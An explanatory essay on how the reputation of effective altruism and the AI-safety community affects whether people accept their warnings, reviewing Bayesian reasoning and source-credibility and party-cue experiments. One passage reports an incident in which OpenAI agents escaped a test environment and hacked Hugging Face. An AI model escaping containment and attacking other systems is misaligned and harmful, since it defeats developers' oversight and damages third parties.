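# Messenger and message: how the reputation of the AI-safety and effective altruism communities affects the uptake of their ideas

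## How a speaker's reputation can change what listeners accept

People judge a claim partly by who makes it, so a speaker's reputation can affect whether they listen to a warning, how much they believe it, and whether they act on it. In 2026 this became a pressing matter for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and for the overlapping community of people who work on the dangers of advanced AI. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives". Since then, as Texas Public Radio noted in *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the Trump administration has criticized effective altruism, and part of the dispute over AI is now about the people who warn of its dangers.

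Two American commentators, one on the left and one on the right, have written about hearing warnings about AI from people they distrust. A writer at Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, admitted not knowing enough to settle how dangerous AI is, and so looked for knowledgeable people who spoke in good faith. Many of them belonged to effective altruism or to two related schools of thought, rationalism and longtermism, whose popular versions the writer considers a mix of absurdity and nonsense. This gave the writer "a lot of pause". In *The Left Is Right About AI*, a senior editor of The American Conservative responded to a milder warning from Ezra Klein, a liberal *New York Times* columnist whom the editor had long attacked. Klein argued that AI systems do not act reliably and that governments should regulate them. The editor was similarly uneasy, citing Klein's earlier positions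 as grounds for suspicion and calling agreement with him an "embarrassing confession", but agreed anyway.

Four terms help separate the things both writers were reacting to. The *messenger*, or source, is the person or group the audience thinks a message comes from. The *message* is the claim and the arguments for it, whoever delivers them. *Source credibility* is how far an audience thinks a source knows the subject (expertise) and is honest about what it knows (trustworthiness). *Uptake* means that the audience notices the idea, believes it, supports a policy based on it, or joins and funds work on it.

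### Effective altruism and the AI-safety community

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that people who ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child ought also to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how effective charities are. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10% of their income to fight global poverty. EA's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, which include AI. Julie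 Pedersen and David Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that 35% of respondents to the movement's own survey made AI risks a top priority and 30% did the same for global health and poverty. Respondents who called themselves highly engaged rated AI higher than the rest did, so an outsider who meets the most active members will probably think EA is mostly about AI.

The AI-safety community consists of the researchers, policy groups and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Some of its best-known figures used to work at AI companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a deep-learning pioneer formerly at Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly at OpenAI. Others came through rationalism, an online movement that formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began arguing in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone.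 Opponents use "doomers", a mostly pejorative label, for people who think advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. A Texas Public Radio guide slightly oversimplifies when it separates the two communities by task, with effective altruists providing the money and "safetyists" doing the research and campaigning. The same guide lists Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute and is not known for funding, among the effective altruists.

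Money and family ties link effective altruism to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of EA causes that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, expected to direct about $1 billion from a single partner to AI work in 2026, according to a recruitment post by its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario runs the company. Dario Amodei says he is not part of EA, but journalists still place him in or near it, so his denial may do little to stop audiences from associating his warnings with the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism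 wants to tell its own story* (2026) that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI. He is right about the past, though a billion dollars a year may have narrowed that gap.

### Four routes from reputation to uptake

Reputation affects whether people give a warning enough time to weigh it. This *attention* route matters most for the general public, who have no duty to follow the subject. A good reputation does not necessarily attract more attention than a bad one. Robinson sees the criticism of 2026 as an opening, because "people are curious to learn about us now", and he points to attendance at a conference in New York that October. He has an incentive to present the criticism favourably, and people who travel to an EA conference are a poor sample of the public. Still, notoriety and attention can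 clearly rise together. According to The Standard, Coxon's resignation post received more than 100 million views, and few of those readers can have heard of him before.

*Belief* is the route most people mean when they talk about credibility. A listener has heard the warning and must decide how much to change their view. The less they can check for themselves, the more their decision depends on the speaker. This route too therefore matters most for the general public, though it also matters for legislators without their own technical staff.

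The American Conservative's editor found Klein's argument sound but was still embarrassed, because a consensus was forming on the right that "AI doomerism" was foolish or worse, and agreeing with Klein meant siding with the wrong people and against the magazine's own executive director. Agreement here signals membership in a group. The resulting embarrassment affects listeners who already believe the message, so better evidence does not remove it. Committed partisans feel it, but it probably matters most for possible recruits, since joining an organisation is far more visible than holding an opinion. One attendee of the New York conference told AFP that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", but outsiders deciding whether to join may not see the difference.

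A speaker's reputation can also affect *association*, meaning whether a partner can safely be seen with the speaker. This matters most for policymakers and for organisations that might lend their names. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in a student paper, shows how the risk arises. It goes through groups that had called for slower AI development and lists past jobs, funders, donations and accounts on an EA web forum. It also lists two members of Congress from opposite parties as recipients of donations from Anthropic, alongside the AI bills they introduced. Whether the article's inferences are fair hardly matters to a politician's office that expects more such lists. A senator may believe a warning and still decline to meet the speaker, which a survey about belief would miss.

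### When it is reasonable to discount a speaker

None of this makes attention to the speaker irrational. On the belief route there is a standard way to work out how much a speaker's word should count, namely Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warns | danger real) / P(warns | danger not real)

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the danger is real before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the probability that this source would warn if the danger were real, divided by the probability that it would warn if there were none. Suppose a listener starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the source would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The fraction is 4, so the odds become 4 to 9, and the listener should now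 put the probability of danger at 4/13, or about 31%. The table compares this source with two others, using invented numbers for all three.

| What the listener thinks of the source | P(warns), danger real | P(warns), danger not real | Fraction | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | about 31% |
| Warns almost regardless | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 11% |
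| Rarely warns without cause | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | about 69% |

The source that warns almost regardless of the facts is the most likely of the three to warn of a real danger, but its warning is nearly worthless as evidence. Its silence would be stronger evidence. If it looked at the question and did not warn, the odds of danger would halve, and the listener's estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%. The source in the bottom row misses more than half of real dangers, but its warning moves the listener furthest because it so rarely raises a false alarm.

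The listener has to estimate these probabilities, mostly from the speaker's reputation. A critic who persuades the public that effective altruists would predict catastrophe whatever happened raises the listener's estimate of the second probability, and can take a listener from 31% to 11% without addressing any argument about AI. Sometimes the critic will be right. A track record is fair evidence, and it can also count in the speaker's favour. The Economist, in a leader that ran in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, credits effective altruists with repeated success in predicting the rapid progress of AI, though it criticises them on many other points.

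The rule also explains the worry at Talking Points Memo better than the writer's remarks about absurdity do. Two fairly reliable sources who reached the same view independently would each multiply the odds by 4, taking a listener from 10% to 64%. If the second source is only repeating the first, the listener should stay at the 31% that one source justifies. People who read the same forums and draw on the same funders fall somewhere between these cases. A listener can therefore reasonably count a hundred warnings from one community as far fewer than a hundred independent ones, even if everyone in it is clever and honest.

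### Argument and authority

A speaker's reputation may matter less when the speaker also gives reasons. The best-known treatment of this within the rationalist community is Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener sensibly believes the geologist and doubts the teenager. Then both present equally good technical cases, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the material, the geologist should now have at best a minor advantage.

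His explanation is about what causes what. When a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts come to believe the claim because they meet those arguments. The expert's belief is thus evidence for the claim only by way of the arguments, and a listener who has them in full learns nothing further from it:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky uses the analogy of a sprinkler that makes a pavement slippery. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Once they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90%, and knowing that it is night no longer affects the estimate. Yudkowsky describes this as knowledge of the sprinkler having "screened off" knowledge of the hour.

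The equation holds for a listener who has the whole argument and can judge it, but Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can ignore authority completely. An experienced authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. Yudkowsky would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. One commenter under the post pointed out that people rarely present a full technical case to a competent audience, and that what they do present is often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another, writing 17 years later, thought the greater danger now was that audiences wrongly believe they can follow the argument, since popular cranks explain themselves better than most experts do.

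Forecasts about AI fit the objectors' view better than the post's. The systems being forecast do not exist yet, much of the evidence about present ones is held inside the companies that build them, and the step from today's failures to a future catastrophe is a judgement that no reference can settle. A layperson cannot simply defer to those who know more, either. Jesse Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes how ordinary readers see some smart people take the possibility of extinction seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense. The speaker will therefore continue to matter a good deal to most listeners.

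Listeners can check parts of the case for themselves, though. The American Conservative's editor came round because, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The editor wrote that it was now established fact that AI agents can go off-script and threaten other systems, and on that narrow point Klein's record no longer mattered. Even The Stanford Review reports the escape as fact, in a piece arguing against the people who drew attention to the incident. The incident does not show that AI will kill everyone, so on that larger claim the editor, like anyone else, still has to weigh how credible the speakers are.

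By Bayes' rule, the less a listener trusts a source, the less its warning should raise their estimate of the danger. If they think the source is equally likely to warn whether or not there is danger, an initial estimate of 10% should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if they think the source is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, which is implausible even for a fanatic. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy, which is common even among people who know better. The Economist complains that critics of AI doomerism find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". A writer at Talking Points Memo, using "ERL" for effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism together, avoids the fallacy: "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

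The kind of flaw a critic finds also affects which claims listeners have reason to doubt. The Economist objects that some effective altruists rank insect welfare above human welfare, and that a crude moral arithmetic lets even a tiny chance of extinction outweigh the needs of people alive today. Someone who shares these objections has a reason to distrust the movement's priorities, including how much it would have society give up to make AI safer, but a much weaker reason to doubt its members' reports of how an AI system behaved in a test.

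## Experiments that kept the message and changed the source

A careful listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a claim from a speaker they doubt. To measure how much people actually discount such claims, psychologists give two groups the same text, attribute it to a different person or publication for each group, and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the named source.

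### The Yale experiment of 1951

A lot of later work builds on an experiment that Hovland and Weiss (1951) described in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. Yale undergraduates in a history course first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, with the relevant questions mixed in among many unrelated ones, and rated the trustworthiness of a long list of sources. Five days later, a guest lecturer, who was actually the senior experimenter, asked them to read a booklet of four articles on current controversies. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication.

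Each topic had one article on each side, both using essentially the same facts, and either article could be attributed to a trusted or a distrusted source. One student might read that an atomic submarine was feasible in an article attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Another might read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

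The table shows net opinion change, which is the percentage of readers who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away from it. The brackets show the share of students who had called the source trustworthy beforehand. The four-week figures are the sum of the initial change and the later change.

| Question | Trusted source | Distrusted source | At once: trusted | At once: distrusted | Four weeks: trusted | Four weeks: distrusted |
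|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should antihistamines stay on sale without a prescription? | A medical journal (94.7%) | A mass-market picture magazine (5.9%) | 22.6 | 13.3 | 16.1 | 20.0 |
| Can anyone build a practicable atomic submarine now? | Oppenheimer (93.7%) | *Pravda* (1.3%) | 36.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 13.9 |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | A planning board's bulletin (80.9%) | A right-wing columnist (17.0%) | 22.9 | −3.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
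| Will television reduce the number of cinemas by 1955? | *Fortune* magazine (89.2%) | A film-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 12.9 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| All four | | | 23.0 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 14.0 |

Immediately after reading, the trusted names had moved a net 23.0% of readers and the distrusted names 6.6%. Most of that gap comes from the articles on submarines and steel. On cinemas, the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, moving a net five students against four. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the rows for single topics are rough and the bottom row is more reliable.

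Distrust did not stop the students from learning. On a quiz about the articles' facts, they got 84.0% right when the source was trusted and 81.5% when it was not, a difference well within chance. Four weeks later the scores were 64.5% and 66.7%. Hovland and Weiss sum up the distrustful reader's reaction as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". In terms of the four routes, the source affected belief but not attention, partly because the experimenter had asked everyone to read every article carefully.

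The name also affected how the students judged the reasoning. Among those who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought that the facts justified its conclusion when a trusted source had signed it, compared with 51.2% when a distrusted source had. Among those who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. A reader's prior opinion made about as much difference as the signature. Both results cast doubt on the idea that people can easily judge an argument separately from its source.

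Nobody read the articles without a name on them, so the experiment cannot separate how much *Pravda*'s name hurt an argument from how much Oppenheimer's helped it. That distinction matters for anyone with a damaged reputation, but Hovland and Weiss left it to future research.

### The sleeper effect

After four weeks, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen, as expected if people forget what they read, but agreement with the distrusted sources had risen. Hovland and two other colleagues had already seen something similar among American soldiers in the Second World War, whose opinions had shifted more nine weeks after they watched an army film than five days after. They called it the *sleeper effect*, in which a message that people at first discount because of its source gains influence over time.

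Their first explanation was that people remember the message and forget who delivered it. The Yale results fit this poorly, because after four weeks more than half the students could still name the distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that the link between the message and its source weakens. A student asked about submarines can still recall, if pressed, that the article came from *Pravda*, but no longer thinks of *Pravda* unprompted and so has no reason to reject the article's claims.

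If that is right, a reminder of the source should bring the discount back. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) restates their results as *d*, the difference between two groups' average opinions divided by the standard deviation of opinions within the groups. Straight after the message, people who had heard the credible source agreed with it more than those who had heard a less credible one, by 0.35. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 among people who got no reminder of the source and 0.75 among those who got one.

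A 1973 review judged the sleeper effect so unreliable that researchers would do better to stop looking for it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports and found a small average rise in persuasion over time, with a *d* of 0.08 or 0.09. They also found one reason for the earlier confusion, which was that the typical experiment had only 27 people in the group that heard the discredited message, too few to reliably detect even a *d* of 0.20.

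The rise was larger than average under some conditions. The arguments must be good enough to persuade on their own, and the bad news about the source must be strong enough to suppress their effect at first, since otherwise there is nothing to recover later. The rise was also larger when people had more ability or motivation to think about the message, and when they learned about the source *after* the message. The order matters because people who know from the start that the source is unreliable may never take in the arguments, while those who find out afterwards already have. One series of 17 experiments suggests that the late news about the source then fades faster than the arguments do.

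The sleeper effect offers little comfort to people who warn about AI. Listeners often learn that a speaker is a "doomer" or an effective altruist before they hear the argument, which is the wrong order for the effect. Opponents who keep repeating the label remind listeners of the source, as Kelman and Hovland did with one of their groups. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when people associate a source so closely with its position that they cannot think of one without the other. "Doomer" is an extreme case because the label itself describes the speaker's position.

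### Arguments, credentials and personal stakes

The Yale students had little at stake in the submarine question. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested whether a speaker's standing matters less when the outcome will affect the listener. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was considering policy changes, then played each of them a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

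The experimenters varied three things independently. Half the students heard that the changes would begin the following year, when they would have to take the exam, and the other half heard that the changes were ten years away. Half believed that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and the other half believed that a class at a local high school had written the report. Half heard eight strong arguments backed by statistics and other data, such as that these exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The other half heard eight weak arguments, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The same man read every version.

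The next table shows how the students then felt about the exam. Higher numbers mean more approval. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam would start | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, high-school class | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, high-school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

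When the exam might start next year, the strong arguments beat the weak ones by about 1.1 points on average, and the expert source beat the high-school class by only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the strong arguments' advantage shrank to about 0.3 and the expert source's grew to about 0.7. In each case, only the larger difference was statistically significant.

Petty and Cacioppo explain this pattern with the *elaboration likelihood model*, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments. On the central route, people work through the arguments and change their minds if the arguments are good. On the peripheral route, they rely on a short cut, such as "experts are usually right". Nobody can think hard about every message, so people take the central route only when they have both a reason to think and the ability to. According to a review that Petty and colleagues cite,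 opinions that people form on the central route last longer and predict their behaviour better.

Chaiken (1980) had already reported a similar pattern. Highly involved people changed their opinions more after hearing six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Less involved people changed theirs more when the speaker was likable, however many arguments they heard. Petty and colleagues pointed out that this test had a weakness, because someone who is barely listening can still notice that a speech has many points and assume it must be right. They kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality, so that only people who thought about the content could tell the versions apart.

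This experiment is also a fair test of Yudkowsky's view that argument screens off authority, which describes how a rational listener should respond. The students who might face the exam came close to that standard. When the arguments were strong, it made almost no difference to them whether the source was a national commission or a high-school class. The students with nothing at stake heard the same arguments in full but still relied largely on the source.

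The arguments also affected how students judged the source. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, while those who heard the weak ones rated them at 4.9. The source labels made less difference, with ratings of 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the high-school class. A source with a poor reputation can therefore gain some credibility during the message, at least with people who listen to the end, as everyone in the laboratory did.

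### How large the effect is

Results from single experiments with a few dozen people per group vary a good deal, so a meta-analysis, which pools many experiments, is a better guide to the size of the effect. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, found that the choice of source explained, on average, 9% of the variance in how far people came to agree with a message. For comparisons between an expert and a non-expert, the figure was 16%.

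Both numbers overestimate the typical effect because the averages cover only studies that reported significant findings. Suppose that the true effect is a *d* of 0.35, or about 3% of the variance, and that many researchers each test it with 30 people per group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.52 to count as significant. About a quarter of the experiments will reach that threshold, mostly those in which chance exaggerated the effect, and their average will be about 0.67. That corresponds to roughly 10% of the variance, more than three times the true figure, even though none of the researchers did anything wrong.

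The 0.35 in this example is the overall estimate from Kumkale and colleagues, who pooled 53 data sets with 4,502 participants and did not select experiments for significance. A *d* of 0.35 means that the average person who heard the credible source agreed with the message more than about 64% of those who heard the other source did. A second method, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments, gave 0.42. At a second measurement, about two weeks later on average, the two estimates had fallen to 0.21 and 0.23.

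These effects come only from experiments in which the change of source worked, because Kumkale and colleagues left out those in which participants did not see the supposedly doubtful source as less credible. If an attack on a speaker does not change what listeners think of the speaker, there is no reason to expect an effect of even 0.35.

The main question was who relies on the source most. Among people with no prior attitude to the topic, the source's immediate effect was 0.75 for those without deep knowledge of it and 0.46 for those who knew more. Repetition also seemed to reduce reliance on the source. People without a prior attitude showed an effect of 0.78 if they met the message once and 0.53 if they met it repeatedly, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who already had an attitude, knowledge made little difference. The effect was 0.33 for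 those who knew less and 0.24 for those who knew more, a gap that chance could easily produce.

So a person's ability to think about the message changed the effect of credibility only when that person was forming an opinion for the first time. This is because someone who has long been for or against gun control can answer a question about it from that opinion, without relying on the speaker's reputation, even when tired or poorly informed. Someone with no opinion has to form one, and if they cannot do so from their own knowledge or the message, they rely mostly on the speaker's reputation.

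This result calls for some caution because the reviewers inferred from the topic whether participants already had attitudes, instead of asking them. They assumed that people had attitudes about abortion but none about, say, peace talks between two unfamiliar countries. That is reasonable on average but will be wrong for some individuals.

Credibility had no smaller an effect on topics of great personal consequence than on topics of little consequence, contrary to what the Missouri experiment would suggest. Among people with prior attitudes, the effect was 0.33 on topics of great consequence and 0.31 on topics of little consequence. Among people without prior attitudes, it was 0.73 and 0.62, though the 0.73 came from only two data sets. A Purdue dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, likewise describes the results of earlier tests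 of stakes as "somewhat unstable".

The review does not refute Petty and colleagues, who changed the stakes within one experiment and kept everything else the same. The reviewers had to compare experiments on different topics, few of which varied the quality of the arguments. Still, there is stronger evidence that people rely on the source when they have no opinion and little knowledge than that they stop doing so once an issue affects them. People may therefore still judge a warning by its source even when it concerns their own survival.

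### Unfamiliar subjects and settled opinions

These experiments cover a narrow range of situations. Most participants in the sleeper-effect studies were American students, and all the participants at Yale and Missouri were. In 72% of the data sets in the 2010 review, people received the message only once, whereas a public controversy goes on for months and opponents respond. The experimenters also chose sources that differed sharply. The Yale students trusted Oppenheimer about seventy times as often as *Pravda*, and few researchers or movements will ever lose that much public trust. A smaller loss of reputation should have a smaller effect.

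Of the three audiences, possible recruits are probably most like the students in these studies in age and education, but the experimenters asked the students only for an opinion, not to commit a year of their working lives. Members of the public can ignore a message that the participants had to sit through, so a bad reputation may drive away more listeners than these results suggest. Policymakers differ most from the participants, since no experiment here involved a legislator or anyone who might face consequences for publicly agreeing with the wrong person.

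With those reservations, the messenger should matter a great deal at first when the subject is unfamiliar. At a *d* of 0.75, the average person who hears a claim from a credible source accepts it more readily than about 77% of those who hear it from a doubtful one. Someone who has never considered whether an AI system could escape its developers' control is roughly in the position of the people with no prior attitude, so the first speaker they hear on the question could have a large influence. That influence may not last. Among people with no prior attitude, the effect fell to 0.35 by the second measurement, a much steeper drop than among those who already had one.

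People who have made up their minds should respond much less to a change of speaker, and perhaps to any message. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) found that people who could recall relevant information changed their opinions little, apparently because they used it to criticise a message they disagreed with. Those who could recall less relied more on outside cues and were more likely to be persuaded. If opinions about AI harden, a better messenger will help the AI-safety community less than one would have earlier, and a bad reputation will also harm it less.

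Kumkale and colleagues expect an exception when people want a group to accept them. Such people may follow a source from that group even against their own prior attitudes and knowledge. The review did not test this, but voters are in that position when their party leader takes a side.

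## Party leaders against arguments

When a party leader takes a side, many voters hear it from someone they have trusted for years. A *source cue* is information about who holds or opposes a view, given with or without arguments. A *party cue* is a source cue that tells people where their party or its leader stands. The Trump administration's criticism of effective altruism in 2026 gave Republicans one. An opposing party cue might pull people away from an argument's conclusion while leaving them as open to the argument as before, or it might stop the argument from persuading them at all. Researchers have found support for both effects.

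### Cohen's welfare experiments

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave students with strong views on welfare a fabricated newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. One version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, and added food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month for at most 18 months in a lifetime, with partial medical insurance and little else. No real American programme was more generous than the first or stricter than the second. In half the reports, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, and the other half reversed those figures. Every report also quoted a politician from each party.

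The students then rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Party backing the proposal | Proposal | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Strict | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Strict | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported even the strict plan when Democrats backed it, and conservatives gave the highest score in the table to a lavish welfare programme. The students did not think their party had influenced them. Asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25.

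Inattention does not explain this. In a later study, Cohen described a job-training programme to liberal students. When the report added that Democrats opposed it, average support fell from 4.97 to 3.67 and the share who wrote an editorial in favour of it from 76% to 29%, although they believed that real policymakers would use what they wrote. Both groups listed about as many thoughts and remembered about as many details, but students who knew of the Democrats' opposition pictured a different programme, one offering menial labour more than good wages.

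Kumkale and colleagues had expected people to follow a group they belong to even when its position conflicts with their own attitudes and knowledge, and the students in Cohen's studies did so. In one study, those who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as those who knew little.

### Adding up and cancelling out

To test whether a cue stops an argument from working, researchers need to compare four groups of people, who get only the cue, only the argument, both, or neither. The table below gives invented average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a policy that the argument supports and the respondents' own leader opposes.

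| | Without the argument | With the argument | What the argument adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Leader opposes, and the effects add up | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Leader opposes, and the cue cancels the argument | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In the middle row the leader has the larger effect. People who get both the cue and the argument end up at 46, below the 50 they would have given with neither, and someone who saw only those two numbers might think the argument had failed. In fact it added 6 points, exactly as it did when there was no cue. Statisticians call the difference between what the argument adds with the cue and what it adds without it the interaction:

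interaction = (both − cue only) − (argument only − neither)

In the middle row this is (46 − 40) − (56 − 50) = 0. In the bottom row it is (40 − 40) − (56 − 50) = −6, so the cue has removed the argument's entire effect.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, ran an experiment with these four groups on 24 policy issues, using 48 messages that contained arguments and evidence. According to *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a release from the researchers' university, MIT, more than 5,000 people took part in September 2021, all of whom had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden the year before. They used a seven-point scale to give their opinions on several issues, such as the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese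 imports. Before they answered, the researchers randomly showed them their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both or neither.

One question was whether the military should be allowed to use techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Some Trump voters read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report as evidence that these techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. It ended with the claim that "America is better than that." Trump had said he believed waterboarding works. The paragraph moved his voters towards its conclusion by a similar amount whether or not they had just learned that he disagreed.

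Across the issues, the leader's position also changed people's attitudes, often by more than the arguments did, but Tappin and colleagues found no evidence that it reduced the arguments' effect. Their results resemble the middle row of the invented table and held across demographic groups and different kinds of party cue. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand concluded that party loyalty has not made persuasion pointless, though each argument may shift opinions only slightly.

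A listener who followed Bayes' rule and treated the leader's opinion and the argument as independent evidence would behave in much this way. The MIT release claims that party cues work because they contain useful information, rather than through blind loyalty. The experiment cannot establish that, because a voter who moved towards Trump out of pure loyalty and then weighed the argument on its merits would give the same answers as one who treated Trump's opinion as evidence. The release also describes the question of why party cues work as unsettled.

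### Why the experiments disagree

Cohen's results conflict with these less than they seem to, because a party cue can outweigh a policy's content without cancelling its effect. In his second study, liberals who didn't know the parties' positions rated the generous plan at 4.75 and the strict one at 3.31. Liberals who were told which party backed the plan they read about gave 5.00 to a strict plan backed by Democrats and 3.20 to a generous plan backed by Republicans. Cohen concluded that these students gave the content no weight. But the same reversal could occur if the effects of party and content simply add together. If Democratic backing raises a rating by about 1.6 points and Republican backing lowers it by as much, party will outweigh a 1.4-point preference for the generous plan, even if that preference is as strong as it was without party cues.

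Cohen left out of that study two groups that could have settled the matter: a generous plan with Democratic backing and a strict plan with Republican backing. His first study included every combination, but its results are mixed. Liberals preferred the generous plan by 1.20 points when Republicans backed the plans, close to their preference without a party cue, but they slightly preferred the strict plan when Democrats backed them. After exclusions, the first study had 72 students in eight groups, or about nine per group, so chance could easily produce such differences.

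Cohen's reports also mostly described a policy, whereas the messages in the 2021 survey argued for a conclusion. He did vary the arguments in the job-training study, where some students read appeals to economic and ethical principles and others read scientific evidence that the programme worked. Students thought the scientific evidence equally strong whether or not Democrats opposed the programme, but the evidence did not measurably raise their support or soften the effect of the party's opposition. This is the closest he came to showing that a party cue can cancel the effect of a good argument. However, the study split only 49 students between four groups, so it could have missed a small or moderate difference.

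The party cues differed too. Cohen told his students that support within a party was nearly unanimous and backed this up with quotations, so they received their party's reasons along with its position. In a follow-up with 29 liberals he removed the quotations, and news of the Democrats' opposition alone still lowered support for the generous plan substantially, from 5.20 to 4.07. The 2021 survey gave the leader's position without any justification. This made its cues less realistic than Cohen's in one respect, because partisan media usually supply a justification, as the survey's designers acknowledged.

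*Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) came closer to the later result. In two experiments, people who had some information about a policy seemed to respond to it at least as much as to cues from party elites, and the cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy. Bullock adds that people rarely have even this much information. But a lack of information cannot explain Cohen's results, because his students read detailed figures and most remembered them accurately. It might help to explain the difference that he recruited committed partisans who felt strongly about welfare, though he found no sign that the most extreme of them followed their party more closely than the others.

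The type of issue probably matters more. Cohen expected party cues to have the most influence on policies whose merits are ambiguous, and little on subjects such as capital punishment, where the moral arguments are familiar. The 2021 survey covered the death penalty, assisted suicide and other long-running controversies. To most voters, a bill on testing advanced AI systems is more like Cohen's invented welfare plans. Their party's position may affect both what they think the bill would do and whether they like it.

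The 2021 survey is much better evidence than Cohen's studies on whether arguments still work when a leader disagrees, because it was far larger and measured the interaction directly. Cohen's studies are more useful as a warning of how far a party can move its supporters on an unfamiliar proposal.

### Newer and related evidence

Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the survey data and obtained the same results, which also held under several additional checks. An error in the original analysis is therefore unlikely, but the reanalysis does not show that the results would hold for new respondents or issues.

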